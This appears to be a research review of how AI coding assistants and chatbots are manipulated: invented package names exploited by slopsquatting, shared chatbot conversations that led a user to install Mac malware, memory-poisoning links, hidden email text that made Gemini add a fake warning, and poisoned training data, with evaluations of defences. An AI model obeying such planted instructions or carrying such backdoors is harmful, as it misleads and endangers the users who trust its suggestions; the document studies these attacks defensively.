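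To exploit invented package names, an attacker needs ones that models produce repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. This makes many of the names predictable, although the test repeated each prompt exactly and real developers vary their wording.

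In the most recent large measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of all responses contained at least one invented name. The one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. It's harder to say whether commercial models have improved since 2024, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked each model which packages its code required, while Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements.

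Smaller models that people run on their own computers can invent package names much more often. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found rates of 0 to 10% on routine requests and 40 to 73% on requests designed to provoke an invented name. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that all eight invented packages.

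Churilov also found that all five models invented the same 104 names. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different names in the data but account for about 42% of the times a model mentioned an invented package. An attacker who registered a few of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. However, the registries' rules block some names. Four of the 104 belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI's security team said its rules left 41 names on an earlier, longer list open to registration.

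### How often attackers use the names

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public from April to November 2026. During that time, someone registered 1 of the 104 listed names and 24 of the 2,178 others, or about 1% of each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, but attackers evidently did not rush to claim the listed names.

Registration doesn't prove an attack either, since researchers and defenders also reserve names. Of the 25 registered packages, one had carried malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. At least 23 further names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Whoever uploaded it may have been relying on typing errors rather than AI suggestions, because many invented names closely resemble real ones.

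If about 3% of responses contain an invented package name, and someone registers about 1% of those names within six months, then roughly 3 responses in 10,000 would point a user to a package that a stranger has since created. Most of those packages may be harmless. The estimate assumes that registered names come up as often as the rest, but an attacker would choose the names that models repeat most.

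### A harmless package with thousands of downloads

The best-known demonstration involved `huggingface-cli`, a Python package that models kept recommending although it did not exist. A real tool has that name, but it installs through a package called `huggingface_hub`. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado describes uploading an empty package under the invented name and recording more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

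This shows that an unclaimed name can attract many downloads, but not how many people followed an AI suggestion. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure for the same package, more than 15,000 downloads, and notes that it isn't clear whether they resulted from generated code. One person or build server can also download a package many times. Someone who knew the tool's name could have guessed the install command without AI, so the baseline *b* was probably above zero.

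Lanyado found the wrong install command in the instructions for a public Alibaba project. Anyone who followed those instructions would have been trusting Alibaba. If the command originally came from a model, the suggestion had reached people who never used one and could not have known that AI was involved.

Package names invented by AI can spread without anyone checking them. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the npm name `react-codeshift` in January 2026, when 237 code repositories already contained instructions to use it. The new package was empty but still got downloads. AI agents installed it, so this case provides little evidence about how people respond to suggestions.

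### PhantomRaven

PhantomRaven is the largest campaign that researchers have linked to slopsquatting. In October 2025, Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* reported 126 npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package looked empty but made npm fetch a second package from an outside server, and this second package collected information from the developer's machine. One was named `unused-imports`, while the genuine tool is `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`.

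Koi Security states that AI assistants suggested such names and that victims installed the packages as a result, but its report includes no conversation or test in which a model suggested one. A person who half-remembers the genuine tool could also leave out the prefix, so the names aren't proof that a model suggested them. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, says that the pattern is consistent with slopsquatting but that names can't prove what an attacker intended. `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and Durnas lists AI recommendations, outdated documentation and automatic reinstallation as possible reasons.

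Whether PhantomRaven was an attack is also disputed. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, reported 88 more packages for the security company Endor Labs. The packages' author then contacted the company, denied any malicious intent and said the aim was to show organisations they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj found that the code gathered email addresses, system details and build-system information, but apparently no passwords or other secrets. They still had good reasons to classify it as malware, because the packages' author had used more than 50 disposable accounts, had not told affected users about any experiment, and could have replaced the code on the outside server at any time.

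PhantomRaven therefore shows that misleading package names can get unwanted code onto real machines, but it is weak evidence that AI suggestions led people to install its packages. Malicious packages are common. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846 in a single campaign in August 2026. With so many, some will have names that a model might invent, whether or not the attackers had AI in mind.

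### Commands from a shared chatbot conversation

The evidence is much better for the attack on the Mac user. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs the attack, which took place on 5 December 2025. The user searched Google for how to clear disk space on a Mac. Links to two shared chatbot conversations appeared near the top of the results, one on ChatGPT's real website and one on Grok's. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation, read its numbered steps, and pasted a command into Terminal, the program that runs typed commands on a Mac.

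The command downloaded a program that asked for the "System Password". The user typed it in, and the program used it to take full control of the computer and then install the Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The user had to cooperate twice, first by pasting the command and then by entering the password.

The advice was credible because it was on a genuine website, appeared under a search result for the user's question, and included assurances that the command was safe and would not touch personal data. People also do use Terminal to free disk space. According to Huntress, macOS showed no warning, because the feature that checks downloaded applications doesn't inspect commands of this kind. Someone taught to look for a suspicious address or an unexpected attachment would have found neither.

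ChatGPT and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page, and the attacker created one for other people to find, without having to corrupt the victim's own assistant. The model may not have written the harmful instructions. IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025) reports a possible explanation from Huntress staff, that the attacker gets the chatbot to display text from an outside file, which then looks like the chatbot's own answer in the shared version. If so, making models better at refusing to write malicious commands would not be enough to stop the attack.

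Accounts differ on how the conversations reached the top of the results. In its own report, Huntress attributes the placement to attackers manipulating search rankings, but its staff described a sponsored result to IT Brew, and Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also attributes the placement to advertisements. An attacker who buys advertisements can choose which searches to target and reach people when they want instructions.

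Tech Edition (2025) describes a similar campaign that the security company Kaspersky found at about the same time. People who searched for terms such as "chatgpt atlas" saw paid advertisements that led to a shared ChatGPT conversation. The attackers had altered the conversation to show only an installation guide, with a single command to copy into Terminal. Here too, the command installed AMOS.

Huntress documents one victim and gives no total. Its researchers got similar results from several differently worded searches about disk space, so many people may have seen the links, but nobody has published how many opened them or pasted the command. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* attributes almost half of its customers' recent reports of data-stealing Mac malware to AMOS, the malware in this case. Criminals also distribute AMOS in other ways, so that figure is little help in estimating the number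 of victims.

Nearly every time this attack succeeds, it causes harm that would not otherwise have happened, because nobody would have typed the command without the suggestion and no later review can undo it. The attacker's disadvantage is that malware can set off an alert, which is what led Huntress to begin its investigation.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes how outsiders can also bias an assistant one user at a time. They do this through the assistant's memory, the feature that keeps facts and preferences from one conversation to the next.

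Some websites have a button for summarising the page with AI, which is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant complies, it treats the instruction as the user's own preference. Weeks later, the user might ask which product to buy and get an answer that favours that company.

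Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

The user acts twice, first by clicking the button and later by following a recommendation. Clicking seems safe because the button does provide the summary it offers, and following the recommendation seems safe because it comes from the user's own assistant, with no visible link to the earlier click. Even a suspicious user might not think to check the assistant's saved memories, where the instruction may be visible.

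These were real attempts at manipulation, but their effect is unknown. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether anyone bought anything. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract with the wrong supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft also says success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Any estimate of the effect would also need a baseline, because people who read a company's website are already more likely than others to become its customers.

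Hidden instructions can also change a summary. In a 2025 demonstration with Google's Gemini, an email contained text that the assistant could read but the recipient couldn't see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a false security warning with a phone number to call. The warning would be credible because it appeared in Google's interface rather than in the stranger's email. The harmful act would be the phone call, during which a criminal could ask for a password. The demonstration did not test how many people would call.

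### The precedent of search autocomplete

People manipulated suggestions long before chatbots existed. Search engines base autocomplete partly on what other people search for. Someone who arranges many searches that combine a common query, such as "best accountant", with one firm's name may get that combination suggested to other users. Those who click on it then see results about that firm, although they had intended to compare several.

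A suggestion of this kind is credible because it looks like a record of what other people wanted to know. It also affects people who don't click it, because just seeing a name listed with a word such as "scam" can connect the two in their minds. Similarly, in the experiments on biased writing assistants, some people's opinions shifted even though they accepted no suggestions.

Microsoft compares planted recommendations with search engine poisoning, in which someone manipulates search rankings to attract visitors. The comparison is useful, but a search engine shows several results side by side, so a user can notice one that looks out of place. An assistant often gives a single recommendation with reasons. To find out what an unbiased answer would have been, the user would have to ask another assistant, or the same one without its memory.

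### Why so few cases come to light

Each report counts something different, and only the report on the shared conversations includes a person who is known to have followed the suggestion.

| Case | Type | What the person does | What is known about numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` test package | Demonstration | Runs an install command | 15,000 to 30,000 downloads, for unknown reasons |
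| Invented name registered with malware | Exposure | Runs an install command | One package, no known victims |
| PhantomRaven packages | Disputed: data taken from real machines, no proven link to AI | Runs an install command | Over 86,000 downloads in the first wave |
| Shared chatbot conversations | Attack with a victim | Pastes a command and enters a password | One documented victim, no total |
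| Buttons that plant recommendations | Exposure | Clicks a link and may later follow advice | 50 requests from 31 companies, no count of users |
| False warning in an email summary | Demonstration | Calls a phone number | No test with users |

Almost all of these cases left traces that outsiders could examine. Packages sit in public registries that security companies scan continuously. Shared conversations are public web pages, and Microsoft could search the links in its customers' email. Any malware involved behaved in ways that security software can recognise.

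An insecure line that a developer accepts in private code leaves none of these traces. The program works, and the company may not keep a record of the suggestion. If a criminal exploits the flaw a year later, investigators will probably find a database query built by joining strings and conclude that someone made a common mistake. To discover an attack, they would have to recover what the assistant displayed and show that someone had tampered with the model, the plug-in or the context. The company will focus on fixing the query, and it has little reason to publish the details.

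The absence of reports about planted coding flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, because such attacks may seldom be discovered. Suppose there had been 500 successful attacks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recognised and made public (both numbers are invented). The chance of seeing no reports would be 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 20, as it might be for malware that triggers alerts, 500 attacks would almost certainly produce several reports.

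It isn't evidence that they are common, either. Criminals may have easier options, such as looking for flaws in ordinary code or stealing files through a malicious editor plug-in. For invented packages, the small number of confirmed attacks is some evidence that such attacks are rare, because many researchers are looking for them in registries that anyone can search.

Package registries may already have better data on package names, because they can log failed requests for packages that don't exist. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* points out that these logs would show which missing packages developers try to install, and so which names are most valuable to an attacker. Researchers could also use the logs to count attempted installations before any attacker was involved, although they would have to separate requests prompted by AI suggestions from typing errors and automated requests.

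## Tests of defences that filter or trace suggestions

Attacks through suggestions leave few traces, so it would help to stop them before a suggestion reaches anyone. Defenders can clean the training data, restrict the model's inputs or check its outputs. Each defence lowers *m*, the chance that the assistant shows a manipulated suggestion. Unlike warnings, these defences don't depend on the developer paying attention.

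### Cleaning the training data

A company that trains a coding model can search its data for planted examples. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested this defence against poisoning that has no trigger. The attacker replaces the secure code in a training example with insecure code that does the same job and leaves the task description unchanged, so there is no odd word to search for.

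Two of the methods try to detect planted examples through statistical differences in a trained model's internal representations of its training examples. Spectral signature analysis looks for outliers along the main directions in which the representations vary, and activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups. Both largely failed, with best F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.40. F1 combines recall (the share of planted examples that a method flags) with precision (the share of flagged examples that are planted), and a perfect score is 1. Even these scores came from datasets in which a fifth of the examples were planted.

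The static analyser Semgrep did better. In a dataset of 1,200 examples, 60 of them planted, it found 35 of the planted examples, missed 25 and flagged 80 clean ones. If the company deleted everything Semgrep flagged, the remaining 25 would still make up 2.3% of the data. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned a model with planted examples that made up 0.2% of the data.

An attacker can run the same scanners as defenders before publishing anything. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested several screens against eight poisoning attacks, some of which disguise the flaw. CodeQL missed between 47% and 100% of the planted files, depending on the attack, and a language-model screen missed between 62% and 89%.

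### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data but can query the model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeScan, a scanner that relies on a side effect of poisoning. Once the first token of the planted code is in place, a poisoned model tends to write the rest, even without the trigger. CodeScan takes 20 harmless unfinished programs, adds the same token to each and collects the completions, then repeats this for other tokens. It replaces names and values with placeholders so that code with the same structure matches. When one structure dominates the completions, a language model judges whether it contains the flaw being scanned for.

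In the main test, on models of about 7 billion parameters, CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and correctly recovered the planted code from 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean models. A scan took just under an hour on average.

The defender has to specify which flaws to look for, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate of 2 in 27 applied separately to each of ten flaws, a clean model would have about a 54% chance of triggering at least one. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two errors. The method also needs programs that a clean model would complete securely. A clean model that routinely joins strings into database queries might therefore look poisoned.

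An attacker's obvious response is to plant a flaw that isn't on the list. Planting fewer examples was a less effective way to evade CodeScan, which could recover the planted code even when the attack seldom succeeded. When the researchers planted three versions of one flaw in a single model, CodeScan missed one but found the other two, which would have been enough to reject the model.

The same paper shows that disguises can soon stop working against newer models. Some of its researchers had earlier used GPT-4 to disguise flaws in code for the CodeBreaker attack. When asked to find vulnerabilities in code disguised this way, GPT-4 caught 12% to 36% and GPT-5 mini about 95%. Every sample was vulnerable, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-5 mini would have flagged safe code.

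Developers can also train models to write safer code. *DeepGuard* (2026) describes security-focused training that adds almost no delay, which is useful for code completion, where speed matters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 20 tokens in 0.064 seconds, compared with 0.167 seconds for CoSec, a method that steers the model as it writes. Such training should reduce ordinary mistakes, but an attacker who publishes a poisoned model can leave it out.

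### Tracing a bad completion to its source

Gao and colleagues' system, CodeTracer, starts after a user reports a bad completion. A language model summarises the completion as a "fingerprint", which describes the unsafe behaviour and the different ways of writing it. CodeTracer then retrieves the 500 training files with the most similar code. Finally, the language model checks each file against the fingerprint for the same unsafe behaviour.

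In the main tests, attackers usually planted 20 files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, and a trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33. Gao and colleagues then removed the traced files, which cut the attacks' success rate on the relevant prompts from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per attack. That is under 0.1% of the 80,000 files, partly because the final step examines only 500. Among the roughly 480 clean files that reached that step, the false alarm rate was between 5% and 15%. Some of those files may contain the same flaw because a programmer made an honest mistake. In any case, deleting 72 extra files from a dataset of this size does little harm.

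Attackers gained little from knowing the method. Padding the malicious function with unrelated code raised the share of missed files to 5%, while adding comments that told the language model to ignore the code left the share at 2%. An attacker could also submit false reports to get harmless files deleted, and Gao and colleagues suggest a quick human review to prevent this.

A larger problem is that tracing depends on someone noticing and reporting a flaw, and developers in the experiments with manipulated assistants often missed the planted ones. Tracing also can't find the source of an attack that uses a planted comment or a malicious plug-in, because the training data is clean. CodeTracer might still wrongly identify some training files as the source.

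### Controlling the context

An assistant could defend against context injection by leaving untrusted material out of the prompt. It would have to block every path into the prompt, including the recently viewed code through which the key leaked in Lyu and colleagues' example. This would also make its suggestions less useful, because it needs definitions from other files.

A less drastic option is to keep the material but mark where each piece came from, for example by separating what Munir and colleagues call regions *D* and *U*. This helps only if the model treats the regions differently. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) cite evidence from a related task, in which models look for vulnerabilities in code and attackers add comments claiming that the code is safe. Isolating the code from such comments worked better than telling the model to distrust them. Another study they cite found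 that misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, though it used only 100 samples.

A completion tool can't just strip all comments, since developers often use them to describe the code they want. It could strip comments from imported files and keep the developer's own. That seems a sensible compromise, but the studies of vulnerability detection don't show how much it would reduce manipulated suggestions.

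Model developers could also train models to treat imported text as data and never as instructions. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't seem to achieve this, since it made almost no difference in Munir and colleagues' results. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could copy a bad example, as models did in the trials by Del Orbe and colleagues, because completion tools are largely meant to imitate nearby code. Support for marking sources and for this kind of training therefore comes from reasoning about how models use context, not from a measured fall in manipulated suggestions.

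### Asking for secure code

A company can add security requirements to every request. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this on 400 generated web applications. The agents Claude Code and Codex CLI each built 100 specified applications twice, once from a plain prompt and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. With the added paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems, down from roughly 20 per application to 13.5. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

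The same paragraph roughly doubled the number of packages that the applications declared, from about three each to more than six. Known serious vulnerabilities in packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number per declared package did not increase. Part of the increase came from agents following the paragraph's instructions to use specific mechanisms, such as password hashing and secure session cookies, in applications that had no use for them. In 38 comparable pairs of applications whose specifications mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of the applications built with the paragraph declared a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it.

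The test used agents that build whole applications, and it counted scanner reports that nobody confirmed as exploitable. Much of the improvement was in settings such as security headers, which single-line suggestions rarely affect. The defence also relies on the model to cooperate, which Tran and colleagues' poisoned model did not do.

### Filtering the suggestion

A filter on the output doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, but it has to assess unfinished code. The joined database query is dangerous if `major` holds text that a user typed, and harmless if the program always sets it to "Physics". The line that sets `major` may be in another file, or the developer may not have written it yet. A suggestion can also stop in the middle of a statement, and some analysers can't process incomplete programs.

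Static analysis can miss most security flaws in partial code. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) found that it caught 6.3% of command injection flaws and 1.4% of null pointer errors, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing.

*Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary analysers with one adapted to incomplete programs. A diffusion language model can revise parts of a draft while other parts are still blank, so when an analyser finds a flawed part, the model can rewrite it. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

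| Analyser | Secure completions | Completions that are secure and work | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 14.7% | None |
| Bandit | 62.7% | 17.3% | 36% |
| Semgrep | 62.7% | 17.3% | 288% |
| CodeQL | 54.7% | 14.7% | Timed out |
| Adapted to partial programs | 80.7% | 24.7% | 6.1% |

Filters for production use have to keep delays short. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes Meta's Code Shield, which scans all code quickly and then runs a slower scan of about 300 milliseconds on suspicious code. In a hand-labelled sample, its detector caught 79% of insecure completions, and 96% of the completions it flagged were insecure. Waiting 300 milliseconds is tolerable in a chat window, but a developer who is typing may have moved on by then. *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime* (2023) reports a detector that works within milliseconds on incomplete snippets. In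 an extension for Visual Studio Code, it reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in edited code by 80%. Its training examples came from running static analysers on open-source code, so it may well miss the same vulnerabilities they do.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that analysers detected only a small part of the insecurity in generated code, and that their flags were barely better than chance at identifying insecure programs. The contrast with Code Shield's 96% may arise because Meta's team labelled completions by hand, while the 2026 paper judged security partly by whether an exploit worked.

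How much a code scanner catches also depends on its rules. *SecReason* (2026) scans code while the model is still writing it, which takes only 0.9% of the generation time on average. Semgrep's standard rules caught 36.7% of the insecure outputs, and rules calibrated to the test material caught 99.7%. A company could tune rules to the mistakes its own assistant keeps making, but not to a pattern it has never seen, which a careful attacker would use.

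### A second model as judge

A language model can weigh context that a fixed rule ignores, although the small model that Munir and colleagues used as a judge missed about a third of the vulnerable completions. Such a judge might also benefit from seeing the scanner's report. Liu and Gao tested what happens when such a report is wrong. They asked models to audit C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version, and attached notes in the style of a static analyser. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

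False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that a model caught by up to 19 percentage points, compared with accurate notes on the same code. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. One DeepSeek model's answers suggest why. It disputed 80% of the false alarms, usually after finding the check in the code, but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, however, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could usually spot a false assurance but seldom checked, a pattern that resembles automation bias in people.

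One defence verified each claim in a separate call and then showed the judge which claims had failed. On new functions, this raised one model's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained only 6 points, which could be chance. The defence did no harm when the assurances were true, but it doubled the number of calls. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify initially raised detection by 18 points, but that gain did not replicate on other functions.

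Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves and used complete functions, so the exact rates may not apply to an editor. The finding still matters for anyone who combines defences. A scanner that misses 40% of flaws and a judge that misses 30% should together miss 12% if their errors are independent. The errors won't be independent if the judge has read the scanner's report that the code is fine. An attacker who hides a flaw from the scanner is then more likely to get it past the judge too.

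### Checking package names

An editor could look up every suggested package in the public registry and hide the ones that don't exist. This would spare developers some failed installations but do little to stop an attack, because trying to install an unregistered package only produces an error. In Churilov's data, the check would have caught about 99% of the invented names but missed the roughly 1% that strangers had registered, which are the dangerous ones. It would also have passed every PhantomRaven package.

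Requiring a minimum number of downloads would help a little, but Lanyado's empty test package got thousands within three months. A list of company-approved packages is much stronger, since an invented name stays blocked even after an attacker registers it. The attacker would have to compromise a package already on the list or get a new one approved. However, developers have to wait whenever they need a new package, and someone has to vet each request. Security prompts of the kind Andročec tested would add to that work by increasing the number of packages.

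### When manipulated suggestions are rare

A filter that looks accurate in a test can produce mostly false alarms in use. If *p* is the share of suggestions that are manipulated, *h* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of all other suggestions that it flags, then

share of flagged suggestions that are manipulated = *p* × *h* / [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*]

Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 suggestions, of which 100 are manipulated and 2,000 are insecure because of ordinary mistakes. Suppose also that a filter, like Code Shield, catches 79% of insecure code, and that it wrongly flags 3% of safe code. All these numbers except the 79% are invented.

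| Suggestion | Total | Flagged | Shown to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 79 | 21 |
| Insecure by ordinary mistake | 2,000 | 1,580 | 420 |
| Safe | 97,900 | 2,937 | 94,963 |

The filter flags 4,596 suggestions, of which only 79, or 1 in 58, are manipulated. Even if it never flagged safe code, only 1 in 21 flagged suggestions would be manipulated, because the filter can't distinguish planted flaws from accidental ones.

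The same filter is quite useful for blocking bad code. It removes 79% of the insecure suggestions of both kinds and 3% of the safe ones, many of which developers would have rejected anyway. If nothing else changed, *m* and the harm the attack adds would also fall by 79%.

That figure assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. An attacker who can test flaws against the filter will choose those it misses. If the filter caught only 10% of the 100 manipulated suggestions, developers would see the other 90 and still lose 2,937 safe ones. If the company uses the same rules to scan code before release, that scan will miss the same flaws.

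## Tests of defences that change how people decide

Filters miss some manipulated suggestions. An editor or an employer can still try to lower *a*, the chance that a person accepts one, by warning people, slowing them down or showing them where to look. Researchers have mostly tested these measures against ordinary AI mistakes, and rarely against deliberately manipulated suggestions.

### Warning developers about insecure password code

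In the most direct test, Naiakshina and colleagues gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task under four conditions. In three of them, developers had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5, an old hash function. Computers can calculate MD5 very quickly, so a thief who copies the database can test huge numbers of guesses against each stored password. MD5 makes a good planted flaw because the code works, the stored passwords look scrambled, and a developer who vaguely remembers that passwords should be hashed will see that they are.

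The researchers tested security prompts, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password guidelines from OWASP (a non-profit that publishes security advice) and NIST (the US standards agency). These measures made developers more aware of security. Bappy and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, add that prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. However, 32% of the developers warned about insecure AI suggestions still accepted a weak implementation because they believed it was secure, and they were often confident in their choice.

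The 32% is imprecise. An equal split would put 19 people in each condition, so if only one group received the notice, 32% would be six people, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 57%. The notice's effect also depends on how many people would have accepted the code without it. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, 70% to 90% of the generation group accepted each planted flaw when given no warning. If the freelancers would have done the same, the notice prevented more than half of the acceptances. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different tasks and tools.

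Some developers probably accepted MD5 because they thought it was good enough. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), a study done before AI assistants were common, one participant said "MD5 with complicated salt is pretty secure". A person who believes this can take a warning seriously, check the code and still conclude the code is fine.

The baseline rate of insecure password storage is also high. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), only a third of developers wrote code that hashed the passwords, and half of those chose an unsuitable method. So about five in six would have stored passwords badly without an attacker. MD5 is a slight improvement for someone who would otherwise have stored them as plain text. Planting MD5 therefore does most of its harm among developers who would have used a modern method. Security instructions, which worked well with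 ordinary assistants, increase the number of those developers.

### What the message tells people

Messages about AI suggestions differ in how much work they leave to the reader.

| What the message says | Example | What the person still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may be wrong | A line under the chat window saying that AI makes mistakes | Which suggestions are wrong, and why |
| This suggestion is suspect | A warning next to the MD5 code | What is wrong with it, and what to use instead |
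| What to check | "For passwords, use Argon2id or bcrypt, never MD5" | Whether the code does this |

A general warning is easy to add, and an attacker can't avoid it by disguising a flaw, because it appears next to every suggestion. But it doesn't help users judge a particular suggestion, and warnings of this kind did not protect writers from biased assistants. A warning about a specific suggestion is more useful, but it requires a detector and covers only the flaws the detector catches.

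Guidance on what to check works even if nobody suspects an attack. One student in the laboratory study by Yardim and colleagues read OWASP's advice on passwords, which recommended Argon2id but included no code. The student looked at a forum thread, asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id" and pasted in the result. The student's program was the only one in the study to earn all seven security points. If an attacker had manipulated Copilot to suggest MD5, the student could have compared that suggestion with OWASP's recommendation.

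The attacker could respond by using the recommended function with weak settings, which a short guideline might not cover. The student also went back to an assistant partly because the guideline had no example to copy. Including working code in the guideline would fix this, and examples from the web protected many of the developers in the poisoning experiment.

Guidance probably matters most for unfamiliar work. In *I know it's not right* (2025), 15 people did security tasks with a chatbot manipulated to give some wrong advice. Their trust in it was related to their familiarity with the task and their confidence in their own judgement. The study had too few participants to measure these effects well, and it did not test a defence.

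### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 online workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). For each photograph of a meal, the workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

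Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Of the three forcing designs, one made people decide first and then let them revise, one hid the suggestion until they clicked a button, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it.

| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
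| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Made the best replacement, across all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, immediate suggestions reduced correct choices by 41 percentage points compared with having no AI. The forcing designs recovered 19 of those points without a significant loss of performance across all meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a delay. Deciding first is not enough on its own, since physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often gave up correct answers they had already given.

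People could see the simulated AI's errors for themselves, because it had overlooked an ingredient on the plate. A database query built by joining strings contains no such clue. Forcing can give people more time and attention but not knowledge, so a developer who has to look at the query for 30 seconds will notice the problem only if they already know the rule about placeholders.

Participants also liked these designs slightly less, though the difference was not significant. When Buçinca and colleagues asked them whether they would like to use the system frequently, the forcing designs scored 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share who made the best replacement despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3%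 to 6%, which could be chance.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not offset the harm from the AI's invented content. People found the extra step too much effort, and they relied on the AI more when they no longer had to write first.

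The same paper recommends forcing people to think only when the AI does not display high confidence. That would save effort when the AI makes only ordinary errors, but an attacker could avoid the check by making the AI display high confidence in the manipulated suggestion.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, came closer to an attack by planting mistakes in three of five writing tasks. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for the tasks. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

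The paper's main finding is that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance the most. But the only significant difference was between the assumptions questions and the what-if questions, and no version differed significantly from the control group. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often, so user satisfaction would be a poor way to choose between designs.

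An analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks appears to contradict the headline result. In it, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions questions were 0.45 times those in the control group. It also gives higher accuracy for tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show lower accuracy. Both adjusted results reverse the raw ones, so the statistical model may have been predicting mistakes instead of accuracy. If so, the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions questions. As published, the experiment is weak evidence for or against them.

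### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help people notice wrong suggestions, but they can also make those suggestions more convincing. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. By that standard, a note that line 12 joins the user's text to the query could help, because the developer can look at that line. A long account of encryption modes probably wouldn't, since many developers would find it as hard to check as the code.

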